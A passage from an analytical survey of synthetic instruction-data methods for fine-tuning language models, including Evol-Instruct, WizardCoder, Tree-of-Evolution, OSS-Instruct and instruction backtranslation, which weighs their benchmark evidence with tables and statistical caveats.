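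The evidence that WizardLM beats ChatGPT on the hardest tasks is thin. Such a result would be remarkable for a small student model, since ChatGPT wrote all the answers it learned from. The standard error of the 8-point gap would be about 5 or 6 points even if all 218 instructions were hard, and it is larger because only some of them are. GPT-4, as the judge, also ranked ChatGPT above WizardLM on these instructions. The 2024 conference version repeats the evaluation with a 13-billion-parameter student, but its text no longer includes the claim.

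Xu and colleagues built the test set themselves. They collected the instructions from sites such as GitHub, Reddit and Twitter, so its strength is that it contains real requests, not products of Evol-Instruct. But they built it because they thought existing test sets had too few difficult instructions. A test with many hard instructions favours a student trained on hard instructions, and by their own account most of what people write is easy or moderately difficult.

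The conference version has better evidence. Xu and colleagues retrained Alpaca on 70,000 examples and replaced its old answers with new ones from ChatGPT. The Alpaca and WizardLM students in this table therefore have the same base model, the same number of examples and the same model writing the answers:

| | Alpaca 13B | Vicuna 13B | WizardLM 13B | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 46.6 | 50.8 | 52.9 | 70.0 |
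| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 41.6 | 52.7 | 50.6 | 47.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 8.4 | 24.3 | 37.2 | 80.8 |
| HumanEval | 9.2 | 12.5 | 24.0 | 48.1 |
| AlpacaEval (wins according to a model judge) | 33.3 | 70.4 | 75.3 | 89.4 |

WizardLM solves about 24 more HumanEval problems than Alpaca, too large a gap to be chance, so the instructions clearly made a difference. It is less clear whether their difficulty mattered, because harder instructions also get longer answers, and the student model learns from every word of an answer. Zhu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TAG-INSTRUCT*, used a related method to make 5,000 Alpaca instructions more complex, and the average answer grew from 160 tokens to about 1,000.

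Xu and colleagues also trained a separate student on the data from each round, using about 52,000 examples each time. The average score over nine benchmarks rose from round to round. The amount of data can't explain the rise, because it stayed about the same, but the length of the answers could.

Training on all 250,000 examples from the same procedure, instead of 70,000, raised the average only from 59.0 to 60.3. This gain is hardly larger than the normal fluctuation, since the average had moved by a point during the last half-pass through the training data.

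The choice of seeds had a larger effect. When Xu and colleagues started from ShareGPT instead of Alpaca, the average rose to 61.9, but the score on school mathematics fell from 37.2 to 31.5. They point out that 4.3% of the ShareGPT instructions were about mathematics, compared with 11.8% of Alpaca's. None of the six prompts is meant to change an instruction's domain, so a subject that is rare in the seeds will probably stay rare after any number of rounds.

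### Difficulty as scored by a model

Whether the rewrites are in fact harder depends on how one measures difficulty. Xu and colleagues mostly asked ChatGPT, which had also written the rewrites. The prompt requests a score from 1 to 10 for "difficulty and complexity" and no reasons. To check these scores, they had GPT-4 and five people rate a sample of 600 instructions:

| Rated by | Alpaca | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
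|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.00 | 5.48 | 6.35 | 6.84 | 7.08 |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 4.68 | 4.90 | 5.37 | 5.54 |
| People | 3.15 | 5.51 | 5.86 | 6.49 | 6.82 |

All three show an increase. In the human ratings, the first of the four rounds accounts for nearly two thirds of it.

In a second check, ChatGPT and the annotators judged which instruction was harder in each of 300 pairs. ChatGPT agreed with the majority of the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.66 against 0.68). But Xu and colleagues drew the pairs at random from ShareGPT, Alpaca and the four rounds, so many of them must have matched a plain Alpaca instruction with a long rewrite of a different one. Such pairs are much easier to judge than a rewrite and the instruction it came from.

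Later studies found smaller increases. Wang, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o label 50 instructions with the topics and skills they involve, and used the average number of labels to measure difficulty. The average was 2.12 for the seeds and 2.38, 2.30 and 2.44 after one, two and three rounds of Evol-Instruct. In *CodeEvo* (2025), five people with programming experience rated the difficulty of programming instructions from 1 to 5, and Evol-Instruct did not consistently make them harder. Both papers promote rival methods, and both samples are small. Still, these results are what one would expect if many rewrites resemble the one about hexadecimal strings.

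Models do not judge difficulty reliably in general. Tabib and Deedar (2025), in *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, found that GPT-4o tended to label hard problems from programming competitions as easy. When it wrote hard problems itself, it labelled almost all of them as medium. Numbers such as the limit on input size were among the best clues to a problem's real difficulty. This makes sense because raising the limit from a thousand items to a million may rule out the obvious solution while barely changing the text.

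In *QuantumBench* (2025), GPT-5 made the opposite error, rating physics questions as harder than human experts did, possibly because long descriptions and many equations made elementary questions look advanced. A tendency to rate longer text as harder would be a serious problem for Evol-Instruct, since its prompts nearly always make instructions longer.

Models seem to have better information about difficulty than the ratings they give suggest. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) describes linear predictors that estimate difficulty from a model's internal activations. For problems from a mathematics competition, the estimates correlated at 0.88 with human difficulty ratings.

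An alternative is to have models attempt the tasks and see how often they succeed. *Code2Math* (2026) uses this measure for rewritten mathematics problems. GPT-5.2 solved 70% of the original problems and between 61% and 64% of the rewritten ones, depending on which model had rewritten them. Impossible problems also have low success rates, so the measure only works together with a check that each problem has a solution, which *Code2Math* includes. Once no model can complete a task, the success rate also can't show whether another rewrite made it harder. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026) stopped after 15 rounds of making computer tasks harder for this reason.

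### Auto Evol-Instruct

The six prompts took expertise to write, and a new domain may need new ones. *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, June 2024) introduced Auto Evol-Instruct, in which a model designs and revises the rewriting rules.

It starts with a single general prompt. The rewriting model lists ways to make the instruction more complex, plans how to combine several of them, and carries out the plan within the usual limit of 10 to 20 added words. Finally, it reviews the result and corrects anything unreasonable.

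A second model, the optimizer, then improves this prompt over about ten steps. Each step works as follows:

1. The rewriting model applies the current prompt to a batch of 10 instructions, possibly several times in a row.
2. The optimizer reads the rewrites and describes what went wrong.
3. The optimizer revises the prompt to fix these problems. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with some randomness, which gives five candidate prompts.
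4. The program tries each candidate on 50 other instructions and keeps the one with the lowest failure rate.

The failure rate is the share of the 50 rewrites whose answers match certain patterns. For example, an answer that begins with "Thank you" and ends with a question mark counts as a failure because it suggests the rewrite was a statement, not a task. An answer that includes "please provide" also counts, since the rewrite has probably lost its input. These rules detect instructions that make no sense as requests, but they don't measure difficulty or correctness. The optimizer's comments are the only part of the loop that could push toward harder tasks.

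Those comments address real problems. Zeng and colleagues examined rewrites of 200 GSM8K problems and found some that contradicted themselves and one that gave away the answer. In another, a man could eat his crackers only after 5 pm, while standing on one foot, blindfolded and reciting the alphabet backward. After 12 revision steps, the rewriting prompt included a consistency check and an instruction to test that the problem is solvable.

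The examples of improved rewrites are less convincing. In one problem, Henry takes 9 pills a day for 14 days. Four of each day's pills cost 1.50 each, and each of the others costs 5.50 more. The improved version is easier than the original because it states that the others cost 7.00 each, so the student no longer has to add 1.50 and 5.50.

Zeng and colleagues compared three kinds of training data, with a smaller and a larger student for each domain. They used only 7,000 to 20,000 seeds and a single round of rewriting.

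| Test | Student | Seeds only | Evol-Instruct | Auto Evol-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | Smaller | 6.88 | 6.80 | 7.51 |
| | Larger | 7.65 | 7.76 | 8.09 |
| AlpacaEval | Smaller | 84.1 | 86.7 | 84.4 |
| | Larger | 88.0 | 89.5 | 91.4 |
| GSM8K | Smaller | 56.9 | 63.2 | 70.7 |
| | Larger | 70.6 | 79.2 | 82.5 |
| HumanEval | Smaller | 57.9 | 61.6 | 65.9 |
| | Larger | 72.0 | 73.2 | 77.4 |

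Auto Evol-Instruct does better in seven of the eight comparisons. The mathematics result is the strongest, since the gap for the smaller student is about 100 problems out of 1,319. On HumanEval, the gap is 7 problems out of 164 for each student, which could be luck.

The optimization accounts for only part of the improvement. In experiments with GPT-3.5 as the rewriter, Evol-Instruct scored 61.4 on GSM8K, the general starting prompt scored 62.7 before any revision, and the optimized prompt scored 64.4. On HumanEval the scores were 61.0, 62.2 and 64.0. Scores fell quickly after 12 steps of revision, and Zeng and colleagues suggest that the prompt had accumulated superfluous rules.

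Searching for a better prompt adds 6,120 model calls regardless of dataset size. This is a 44% increase over the calls Evol-Instruct needs for 7,000 mathematics problems, but would be negligible for a million.

Other teams have not consistently found Auto Evol-Instruct to be better. Wang, Zhou and colleagues used the same model to rewrite instructions with its published prompt and with the original Evol-Instruct prompts, then trained three students on each dataset. Auto Evol-Instruct had the higher average for all three, by 0.6 to 1.4 points. On HumanEval it was slightly ahead for one student, behind for another and level for the third. Zhu and colleagues found the reverse when the same 72-billion-parameter model wrote the data. Their Evol-Instruct student won 36.3% of comparisons on a newer version of AlpacaEval, against 31.7% for Auto Evol-Instruct, and it also led on Arena-Hard, a test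 with difficult user questions. When a much smaller model wrote the data, the results were mixed. Both teams used the two methods as baselines to beat, so neither had an obvious reason to favour one.

### When added difficulty stops helping

Harder instructions help weak students more than strong ones. Wang, Zhou and colleagues trained each student on the seeds alone and on three rounds of Evol-Instruct data:

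| Student | Average, seeds | Average, Evol-Instruct | HumanEval, seeds | HumanEval, Evol-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 33.9 | 40.0 | 39.6 | 53.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 41.6 | 47.4 | 45.7 | 59.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.0 | 59.0 | 78.0 | 78.7 |

Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest of the three, gained nothing on average from three times as much data. Wang, Zhou and colleagues think that it had already learned what the seeds contain, and that rewriting one instruction at a time adds too little that is new. The comparison does not separate difficulty from size, so the other two students' gains may come partly from the larger dataset.

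Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, did separate them. They measured the difficulty of mathematics problems by the length of the worked solution, and varied difficulty and the number of examples independently. For a fixed number of examples, problems of medium difficulty worked best. The best difficulty increased with more examples or a stronger student model.

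They attribute this to two kinds of error. A student trained on easy problems learns them well but does not carry the skill over to harder ones. A student trained on very hard problems has too few examples to learn even those, and gets worse at easy problems it could solve before. More data reduces both errors and makes hard problems learnable.

In one dataset, training on the middle third gave a score of 68.3 on a mathematics test, while the easiest and hardest thirds gave 61.1 and 61.7. In two other datasets, the easiest third was best. The work covers mathematics and science, not programming, but it somewhat supports the caution behind the word limit. It also implies that no single number of Evol-Instruct rounds is right in general. Four rounds may be too many for a small student model with 5,000 examples and too few for a strong one with a million. Reinforcement learning, where a model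 learns from its own attempts, seems to have a similar optimum difficulty. In *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning* (2025), the model learned most from problems of intermediate difficulty, and the training method kept the model's average reward near one half.

Repeated generation can also fail because the tasks stop making sense. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) examines R-Zero, a training loop in which one model writes questions and another learns to solve them. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. R-Zero keeps questions according to how consistently the solver answers them, and this filter made things worse, because only 27.6% of the questions it kept in the fifth round were valid. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) reports a similar decline for a model that works with images, whose scores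 mostly peaked in the fifth or sixth round and then fell. Both loops probably deteriorate faster than Evol-Instruct, because their question writer changes during training, while Evol-Instruct uses a fixed ChatGPT. But Evol-Instruct also feeds each round's output into the next and doesn't check whether instructions are valid, so an instruction that stops making sense in round 2 can go through two more rewrites.

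Checking the results seems to prevent some of this. In *EvoMCP* (2026), which rewrites tasks for models that use software tools, the student model learns only from demonstrations that a verifier has accepted, and it improved in all three rounds. Infinity Instruct, a large instruction dataset from 2025, still uses Evol-Instruct to rewrite instructions, but *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets* (2025) describes an added step in which a strong model judges each rewrite's quality and similarity to the original.

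## Applying both methods to programming problems

Researchers adapted both methods to programming in the first half of 2023. Sahil Chaudhary generated 20,000 programming examples with a version of Self-Instruct, and a group at Microsoft and Hong Kong Baptist University then used a version of Evol-Instruct to make them harder.

### Code Alpaca

*Code Alpaca* (Chaudhary, 2023) uses Alpaca's procedure with two changes. Chaudhary replaced the 175 general seed tasks with 21 programming tasks and edited the prompt to ask only for programming tasks. After a trial run of 2,000 examples, he used text-davinci-003 to generate the full set of 20,000 for less than $200. About 40% of the examples pair the instruction with an input, such as a SQL query to amend.

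If Chaudhary also kept Alpaca's three seeds per prompt, the 21 seeds allowed only 1,330 sets of three, compared with about 878,000 for Alpaca, and each seed appeared in about one prompt in seven.

*Code Alpaca* prompts the model for 20 tasks at a time, with varied verbs and a mix of writing, editing and optimizing code. The prompt keeps some of Alpaca's general rules, such as a ban on asking the assistant to wake the user at 5 pm. Its example of a task that needs no input is "write a python program to load a file". If Chaudhary left Alpaca's word filter unchanged, it would have removed this example because of the word "file".

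The prompt also suggests a length of one or two sentences, which probably kept most tasks small. No step runs the code, and Chaudhary had not yet evaluated the trained models when he released the data.

### The five rewrites

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2023) used Code Alpaca as the seed set for Code Evol-Instruct in *WizardCoder*. They used a much shorter prompt than those of the original Evol-Instruct, asking ChatGPT to make a "programming test question" a bit harder. The prompt includes one of five suggested methods but allows others. Genetic-Instruct later reused the five methods.

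The last column of this table has an invented example of each, based on the problem of finding the positions of two numbers that sum to a target:

| Rewrite | What the prompt suggests | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| New constraint | Add constraints and requirements, in about 10 more words | The two numbers must not be next to each other in the list |
| Rarer requirement | Replace a common requirement with a less common and more specific one | Find two numbers whose bitwise XOR is the target, instead of their sum |
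| More reasoning | Add reasoning steps if a few logical steps would solve the problem | Find every pair that sums to the target and return the pair with the largest product |
| Wrong code | Provide erroneous code as a reference, to mislead | Add a "reference solution" that can pair a number with itself |
| Time or space limits | Propose higher time or space complexity requirements, but not frequently | Solve the problem in time proportional to the length of the list |

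The time limit changes the program most. The simple solution tries every pair, which means up to about 500 billion pairs for a list of a million numbers. A faster program goes through the list once and remembers where it saw each number:

```python
def two_sum(nums, target):
    seen = {}
    for i, x in enumerate(nums):
        if target - x in seen:
            return [seen[target - x], i]
        seen[x] = i
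```

For the list [3, 8, 5, 12] and the target 13, the program reaches 5, finds 8 among the numbers it has already stored, and returns their indices, [1, 2]. A student model that learns to store earlier numbers for lookup can use this technique in many other problems.

New constraints, time limits and wrong code can all make a problem contradictory or unsolvable. In the list above, 8 and 5 are the only pair that sums to 13, and they are neighbours, so the new constraint leaves the problem with no answer for this input. The problem statement doesn't specify what to return when there is no answer. Constraints also accumulate over rounds, so a new one may conflict with an earlier one.

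A rewritten problem can set a time limit that is impossible to meet. If it asked for logarithmic time on an unsorted list, the program would have to skip most of the numbers and could miss one it needs. The prompt's phrase "higher time complexity" describes a slower program, though Luo and colleagues presumably wanted stricter limits. The prompt also asks ChatGPT not to add these limits frequently, which is hard to follow because ChatGPT is given only one problem at a time.

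Wrong code causes trouble when it conflicts with the text. For example, if the text calls for positions but the code returns the numbers themselves, ChatGPT may fail to identify which is wrong and copy the code's error into its answer.

Rarer requirements usually leave a problem solvable, but the old tests may no longer fit. Suppose a problem that asks for the sum of two numbers is changed to ask for their bitwise XOR, which compares the numbers in binary and puts a 1 wherever their digits differ. If the old test uses 8 and 5, a program that still adds them would pass despite solving the wrong problem, because their sum and their XOR are both 13.

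Luo and colleagues describe no check for problems of this kind. Each round produced between 18,800 and 19,700 examples from roughly 20,000 instructions, so any filtering could have removed only a few percent.

### Three published examples

The appendix to *WizardCoder* shows three instructions over three rounds of rewriting. The first is to write a MongoDB query that selects all clothes. Successive rewrites exclude one brand, add a price range, restrict the colour, and limit the results to the ten most recent items. The final task is solvable and looks like something a shop would need, but the rewrites mostly add conditions, and anyone who can write two conditions can probably write five.

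The second example asks for a model that recognizes handwritten digits. The round 2 version allows 500 training images and requires transfer learning (reusing a model trained on other data). The round 3 version repeats both requirements and adds only that the model should be a convolutional neural network, a standard type for images. It also includes the phrase "in this new version of the task", which would be unclear in training a student model that was not given the old version.

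The third example begins with a Java class that stores students and their courses. By round 2, it has become a student database with grades, statistics and error handling. In round 3, ChatGPT changes the subject from students to a library and adds a requirement to calculate the average reading time of each book. Library records show how long someone borrowed a book but not how long they spent reading it.

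Luo and colleagues chose to publish these examples, so the average rewrite is probably no better. The examples still suggest that real difficulty increased more in the first two rounds than in the third.

### When to stop rewriting

The original Evol-Instruct ran for a fixed four rounds. Code Evol-Instruct instead uses the student's score to decide when to stop:

1. ChatGPT rewrites the instructions from the previous round and answers the new versions.
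2. The new examples join the seeds and all earlier rounds in one training set.
3. The student trains on this set.
4. The student attempts a development set, which is a set of problems kept apart from both the training data and the final test. If its score has dropped, the rewriting stops.

The development set contains 400 problems from the training and development parts of MBPP. Scores on both this set and HumanEval were highest after three rounds. The seeds and the examples from those three rounds total about 78,000. Luo and colleagues trained two student models on them, StarCoder with 15 billion parameters and the Python version of CodeLlama with 34 billion.

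The rule is sensible but noisy. With 400 problems and a score near 50%, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, so a small drop may be due to chance. The rule also wastes at least one round of rewriting, because it stops only after the score falls.

The choice of problems for this step matters too. Lee (2023), in *Data Leakage in WizardCoder*, accused the team of stopping at the round where the HumanEval score peaked and reporting that score. The later conference version of *WizardCoder* describes using the MBPP development set instead. Even if HumanEval did guide the choice, "data leakage" is a strong term for it, because the student is never trained on the test problems. Choosing the best of four or five rounds can, however, raise a score by a few points through luck.

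Lee's own evidence supports an improvement. He cites Owen Colegrove's tests on two sets of problems from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews. The 34-billion-parameter WizardCoder solved 12.2% and 9% of the medium-difficulty problems in the two sets, while CodeLlama solved 2.4% and 3%. Neither model solved any of the hard problems.

StarCoder's scores also rose in all eight languages other than Python that Luo and colleagues tested, including from 15.5% to 33.5% in R and from 21.8% to 27.1% in Rust. On DS-1000, which has 1,000 data science problems that depend on particular software libraries, the score rose only from 26.0% to 29.2%. Rewritten short exercises probably give the model little practice with the details of a library.

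Three rounds may not be best for every student model. *Instruction Fusion* (2023), which creates new instructions by merging existing ones, also tested different amounts of ordinary Code Evol-Instruct data. The 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama did best with 30,000 rewritten examples, while the 34-billion-parameter version showed no such limit in the range tested. This fits the finding by Liu, Chen and colleagues that stronger students can use harder data.

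### Each round by itself

A training set that grows every round can't show whether the later rewrites are better or whether the student just benefits from more examples. Luo and colleagues therefore also trained a separate student on each round alone. The last column converts their HumanEval scores into problems solved out of 164:

| Training data | Examples | HumanEval | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
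| Seeds (Code Alpaca) | 20,000 | 45.7% | 75 |
| Round 1 | 18,800 | 56.1% | 92 |
| Round 2 | 19,700 | 53.0% | 87 |
| Round 3 | 19,300 | 54.3% | 89 |
| Round 4 | 19,000 | 51.2% | 84 |

The whole gain comes from the first rewrite. If the two scores are treated as independent, the difference between the seeds and round 1 is nearly twice its standard error, so it is probably real. The differences among the four rewritten rounds are small enough to be due to chance, so there is no evidence here that rewriting an example more than once makes it more useful than rewriting it once.

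Later rounds may still help as additional data. The 15-billion-parameter student trained on the seeds and three rounds together solved 98 problems with one attempt at each. That is six more than the student with only round 1, but it used about four times as much data, and the difference could also be due to chance.

### Complexity or better answers

Luo and colleagues conclude that the main cause of the improvement is more complex instructions. They reach this conclusion mostly by ruling out alternatives.

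The number of examples hardly varies in the table, so it doesn't explain the gain. The amount of text might, because harder problems have longer answers. When each student was trained on about 2.3 million tokens, the one trained on the seeds scored 44.5% and the one trained on round 1 scored 51.8%, a gain of 12 problems instead of 17. Some of the original gain may therefore come from longer text, though a difference of five problems could also be noise.

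They also checked whether rewriting had made the training problems more like HumanEval. For each HumanEval problem, they found the most similar training example in each round and had GPT-4 rate the similarity from 1 to 10. The ratings were low in every round and did not rise with rewriting.

None of these tests rules out better answers as an explanation. text-davinci-003 wrote Code Alpaca's answers, while gpt-3.5-turbo, a version of ChatGPT, answered the rewritten instructions. Luo and colleagues do not say in the main text or the appendices that they replaced the old answers. If they kept them, the student trained on the seeds and the one trained on round 1 learned from different models as well as different problems.

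The table fits this explanation well. The model that writes the answers changes only once, between the seeds and round 1, and the score's only jump comes at the same point. But complexity could produce the same pattern, since the original Evol-Instruct raised difficulty the most in its first round.

Training a student on gpt-3.5-turbo's answers to the original 20,000 instructions could separate the effect of the rewritten instructions from that of the answers. *WizardLM* reports this experiment with Alpaca's instructions, and the rewritten ones still had a large advantage on HumanEval. The rewrites for code therefore probably helped too, but this result doesn't show how much of the 10-point gain they caused. The quality of the answers also matters. When Luo and colleagues used CodeLlama-Instruct to write the data, its answers were so weak that they trained it on Code Alpaca before using it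 to generate answers.

There is also little direct evidence of how much harder the problems became, since *WizardCoder* reports no difficulty ratings. Raters in *CodeEvo* found Evol-Instruct's versions harder than the seed problems on average, though not consistently.

*How Do Your Code LLMs Perform?* (2024) scores complexity and answer quality separately. For quality, a model writes tests for each answer, and the score is the number of tests the answer passes. For complexity, a second model learns to predict how many rounds of Code Evol-Instruct an instruction has been through. The complexity score is reliable only if every round makes a problem harder. The digit-recognition task above would get a higher complexity label in round 3 than in round 2, although nearly all its requirements are the same.

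### Tree-of-Evolution

Code Evol-Instruct rewrites each instruction once per round and starts the next round from that rewrite, even if it is worse than the previous version. *Tree-of-Evolution* (Luo, Li et al., 2025) replaces this chain of rewrites with a tree. It rewrites each problem in up to three different ways and continues only from the rewrites that score well.

The trees start from 5,000 random pieces of code from GitHub, as in OSS-Instruct. GPT-4o writes all the problems and answers, and the procedure works as follows:

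1. GPT-4o reads a piece of code, lists the concepts in it, plans a problem that uses several of them, and writes the problem. It does this up to three times for each piece.
2. GPT-4o rates how challenging each problem is from 1 to 10, after explaining its reasons.
3. A second model turns each problem into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program finds the closest match among the most challenging problems from the other trees. Ten times the distance to that match is the diversity score.
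4. The program adds the two scores. It keeps the top 75% of problems, and ends any branch where a problem scores lower than the one it came from.
5. For each surviving problem, GPT-4o sees the text and both scores. It then plans and writes up to three new problems that should be more challenging and more unusual.

Without pruning, the three rounds of writing, counting the first problems, could yield 15,000, 45,000 and 135,000 problems. Luo, Li and colleagues selected about 75,000, starting with the highest-scoring problems in each round and skipping those too similar to others from the same tree. GPT-4o then answered the selected problems.

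The prompt for new problems does not specify a kind of rewrite, so the topic can change a lot. One tree starts with a two-line function for linear interpolation, which finds a value part of the way between two others. GPT-4o turned it into a problem about blending two colours, which scored 5.0 for challenge and 4.42 for diversity. One successor, which scored 8.0 and 5.60, is to generate a map of imaginary terrain based on Perlin noise, a technique from computer graphics. Another successor is to generate an image of the Mandelbrot set, a well-known fractal.

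The first two problems are both flawed. The colour problem requires rounding to the nearest whole number, but its expected blend of pure red and pure blue is (127, 0, 127). The exact red and blue values are 127.5, which Python's rounding function turns into 128, so a program that follows the instructions does not produce the expected output. The terrain problem defines rock as the last type, with a threshold of 0.9, but the noise can go up to 1, so it is unclear what type the highest points should be. It also allows the programmer to use an existing noise library, which removes much of the difficulty that presumably led to its score of 8.

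The scores measure challenge and diversity, and a contradictory problem can score high on both. Luo, Li and colleagues left improvements to the answers, such as running the code, for other work. The rule is also looser than the prompt because it adds the scores together. GPT-4o is supposed to improve both, but a problem that gains two points for challenge and loses one for diversity still passes.

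To test whether the scores are useful, they split the final data at a total score of 10 and trained a 7-billion-parameter student model on each part. The student trained on the higher-scoring problems solved 78.7% of HumanEval+ and 68.8% of MBPP+, compared with 76.8% and 66.9% for the other. It did better on both tests, but by only three problems on HumanEval+. Training on both parts together gave the best results, 80.5% and 69.8%, so the lower-scoring problems were still useful.

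Tree-of-Evolution did better than OSS-Instruct and Code Evol-Instruct in its own paper's comparison. That comparison doesn't show which change mattered, because the method adds branches, scores, pruning and feedback at the same time.

*Optimizing Instruction Synthesis* (2024) separates two similar changes for general instructions. It compares random rewriting with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries several branches and spends more effort on the promising ones. It does so both with the usual Evol-Instruct rewrites and with a larger set. These are the average win rates on AlpacaEval for four student models:

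| | Random rewriting | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Usual rewrites | 54.3% | 55.2% |
| Larger set of rewrites | 56.7% | 59.3% |

The search added less than a point on average with the usual rewrites, and almost nothing for one of the student models. It added about 2.5 points with the larger set, and all four students improved by more than 2. This makes sense, because choosing among similar branches is of little use. So Tree-of-Evolution's open-ended prompt may matter as much as its scoring, although these results are for conversation and may not carry over to code.

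## Generating problems from existing source code

Wei and colleagues argue that data generated using Code Alpaca's 21 seeds and Code Evol-Instruct's five rewrites inherits the biases of both the seeds and the generator. People have written an enormous amount of code for purposes that few exercise writers would think of. A method that starts from this code gets some of its variety from outside the model.

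### OSS-Instruct

Wei and colleagues published OSS-Instruct in December 2023. It works as follows:

1. Collect fragments. The program takes 80,000 files from a public collection of openly licensed code. Half are in Python, and 5,000 each are in C++, Java, TypeScript, Shell, C#, Rust, PHP and Swift. It cuts 1 to 15 consecutive lines at random from each file.
2. Write a problem and a solution. ChatGPT sees one fragment and a request to "gain inspiration" from it for a high-quality programming problem. The problem must be completely self-contained, so it has to include any code or context it relies on. ChatGPT writes the solution in the same reply.
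3. Clean the data. The program removes duplicates, examples that share a fragment, and the few that contain benchmark problems. About 75,000 examples remain.
4. Train the student on these examples, going through them twice.

In step 2, Wei and colleagues had ChatGPT always pick the most likely next word so that each solution would match its problem. OSS-Instruct doesn't need the randomness that Self-Instruct uses to get new tasks out of similar prompts, because every OSS-Instruct prompt contains a different code fragment.

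The fragments can be tiny. One is a single line from a shell script:

```
python3 makeErrorFile.py data/test_dataset_14 14
```

This line runs a Python program on a dataset. ChatGPT had neither the program nor the dataset, and turned the line into the problem of writing a Python program that generates an error file from a given dataset. Its solution reads the dataset line by line, collects the error lines and writes them to a new file.

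Another fragment is only the comment "Set degrees", and ChatGPT turned it into a class that converts temperatures between Celsius, Fahrenheit and kelvin. The original code may well have been about angles, but the new problem only has to make sense by itself. A third fragment consists of three import lines, one of them for a simulator of electric motors. It led to a task about training a program to control a motor, a subject unlikely to come up in a list of 21 seeds.

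Some solutions are incomplete, with a placeholder where part of the code should be. Wei and colleagues kept them because they thought a student model could still learn from the rest. When they removed about 7,000 such examples, the student's score on HumanEval+ went from 55.5% to 54.9%. That is a difference of one problem, which is too small to show whether the incomplete solutions helped or hurt.

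### Training on the code itself

Training directly on real code would be simpler than generating problems from it. Wei and colleagues tried this with 75,000 functions from the same files. They trained the student, the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama-Python, to complete each function from its opening line and comment. The last column is the average over Java, JavaScript, C++, PHP, Swift and Rust on MultiPL-E, a set of problems for testing models in many programming languages.

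| Training data | HumanEval+ | MultiPL-E |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 29.6% |
| 75,000 comments with their functions | 34.1% | 24.1% |
| 75,000 OSS-Instruct examples | 55.5% | 37.8% |

Training on the real functions didn't help in Python and made results worse in the other languages, even though their format is almost the same as HumanEval's. Wei and colleagues suspect that the comments and functions often don't match. This is plausible, since programmers write comments for readers who can already see the code. A comment like "same as above, but for the new format" is useless as an instruction.

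The experiment shows that raw code is a poor substitute for generated problems, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the code fragments, because ChatGPT wrote all the OSS-Instruct solutions and none of the real functions. Testing that effect would require generating 75,000 problems with the same ChatGPT model but without the fragments.

The closest thing to such a test is the version of WizardCoder with the same base model. It was trained on a similar number of examples, which ChatGPT wrote without code fragments, and it scored 40.9% on HumanEval+, solving 24 fewer problems than the OSS-Instruct student. The fragments probably explain part of the gap, but WizardCoder's data came from an earlier version of ChatGPT, so it is hard to say how much.

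Wei and colleagues also trained on the Python and non-Python examples separately. Training on only the 32,000 non-Python examples raised the Python score from 34.1% to 44.5%, while training on only the 43,000 Python examples raised it to 47.6%. Much of what the student learned therefore can't have been specific to Python. As with Self-Instruct, some of it may simply be how to respond to a request.

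### Adding evolved examples

Wei and colleagues trained the same student further on about 110,000 examples from an open reproduction of Evol-Instruct. The student's HumanEval+ score rose from 55.5% to 66.5%, and they conclude that the two methods complement each other.

This would follow if the evolved examples alone gave a lower score, but they don't seem to. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *InverseCoder*, trained the same base models on the evolved examples only. The table compares their students with those of Wei and colleagues, whose HumanEval+ score is slightly higher here because it comes from a later version of the leaderboard:

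| Base model | Test | Evolved examples only | OSS-Instruct, then evolved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-Python 7B | HumanEval+ | 68.9% | 67.7% |
| | MBPP+ | 59.3% | 60.1% |
| | MultiPL-E | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| | DS-1000 | 40.2% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | HumanEval+ | 73.2% | 71.3% |
| | MBPP+ | 67.5% | 69.0% |
| | MultiPL-E | 61.2% | 62.0% |
| | DS-1000 | 42.2% | 41.2% |

The students trained without OSS-Instruct score higher in five of the eight rows, mostly by amounts that could be chance. So combining the two datasets does little harm, but the 11-point gain is little evidence that OSS-Instruct contributed anything to the final score. GPT-4 wrote the evolved examples, while the weaker ChatGPT wrote the OSS-Instruct ones. A student trained on 110,000 answers from GPT-4 may gain little from ChatGPT's, wherever the problems came from.

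### Writing instructions for existing answers

OSS-Instruct uses a piece of real code for ideas and then discards it. The reverse approach keeps an existing text and has a model write an instruction that the text would answer.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, did this for general text. The name comes from machine translation, where researchers take good sentences in the target language and have a model translate them backwards to get training pairs. Their method has five steps:

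1. Start with 3,200 pairs of instructions and answers that people wrote.
2. Train LLaMA on these pairs in reverse, so that it learns to produce the instruction from the answer.
3. Apply this reversed model to 502,000 passages from web pages, to get a candidate instruction for each.
4. Train a second copy of LLaMA on the 3,200 pairs in the normal direction, and have it rate every new pair on a five-point scale.
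5. Train on the seeds and the best-rated pairs, then use the improved model to rate all the pairs again and repeat the training once.

The strictest selection kept 41,821 pairs, about one in twelve. The student kept improving as it got more of the selected pairs, but without selection it did not improve however many pairs it got. Most web pages don't answer any question that someone would ask an assistant, so it makes sense that most of the pairs were useless.

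The 65-billion-parameter student won 83.7% of comparisons with text-davinci-003. A LLaMA of the same size won 71.8% after training on 9,000 human-written examples from the same source as the seeds. GPT-4 judged the comparisons, and its bias toward long answers may have helped the student, since the selected web passages are about 55% longer than the seed answers. However, human raters showed roughly the same preferences.

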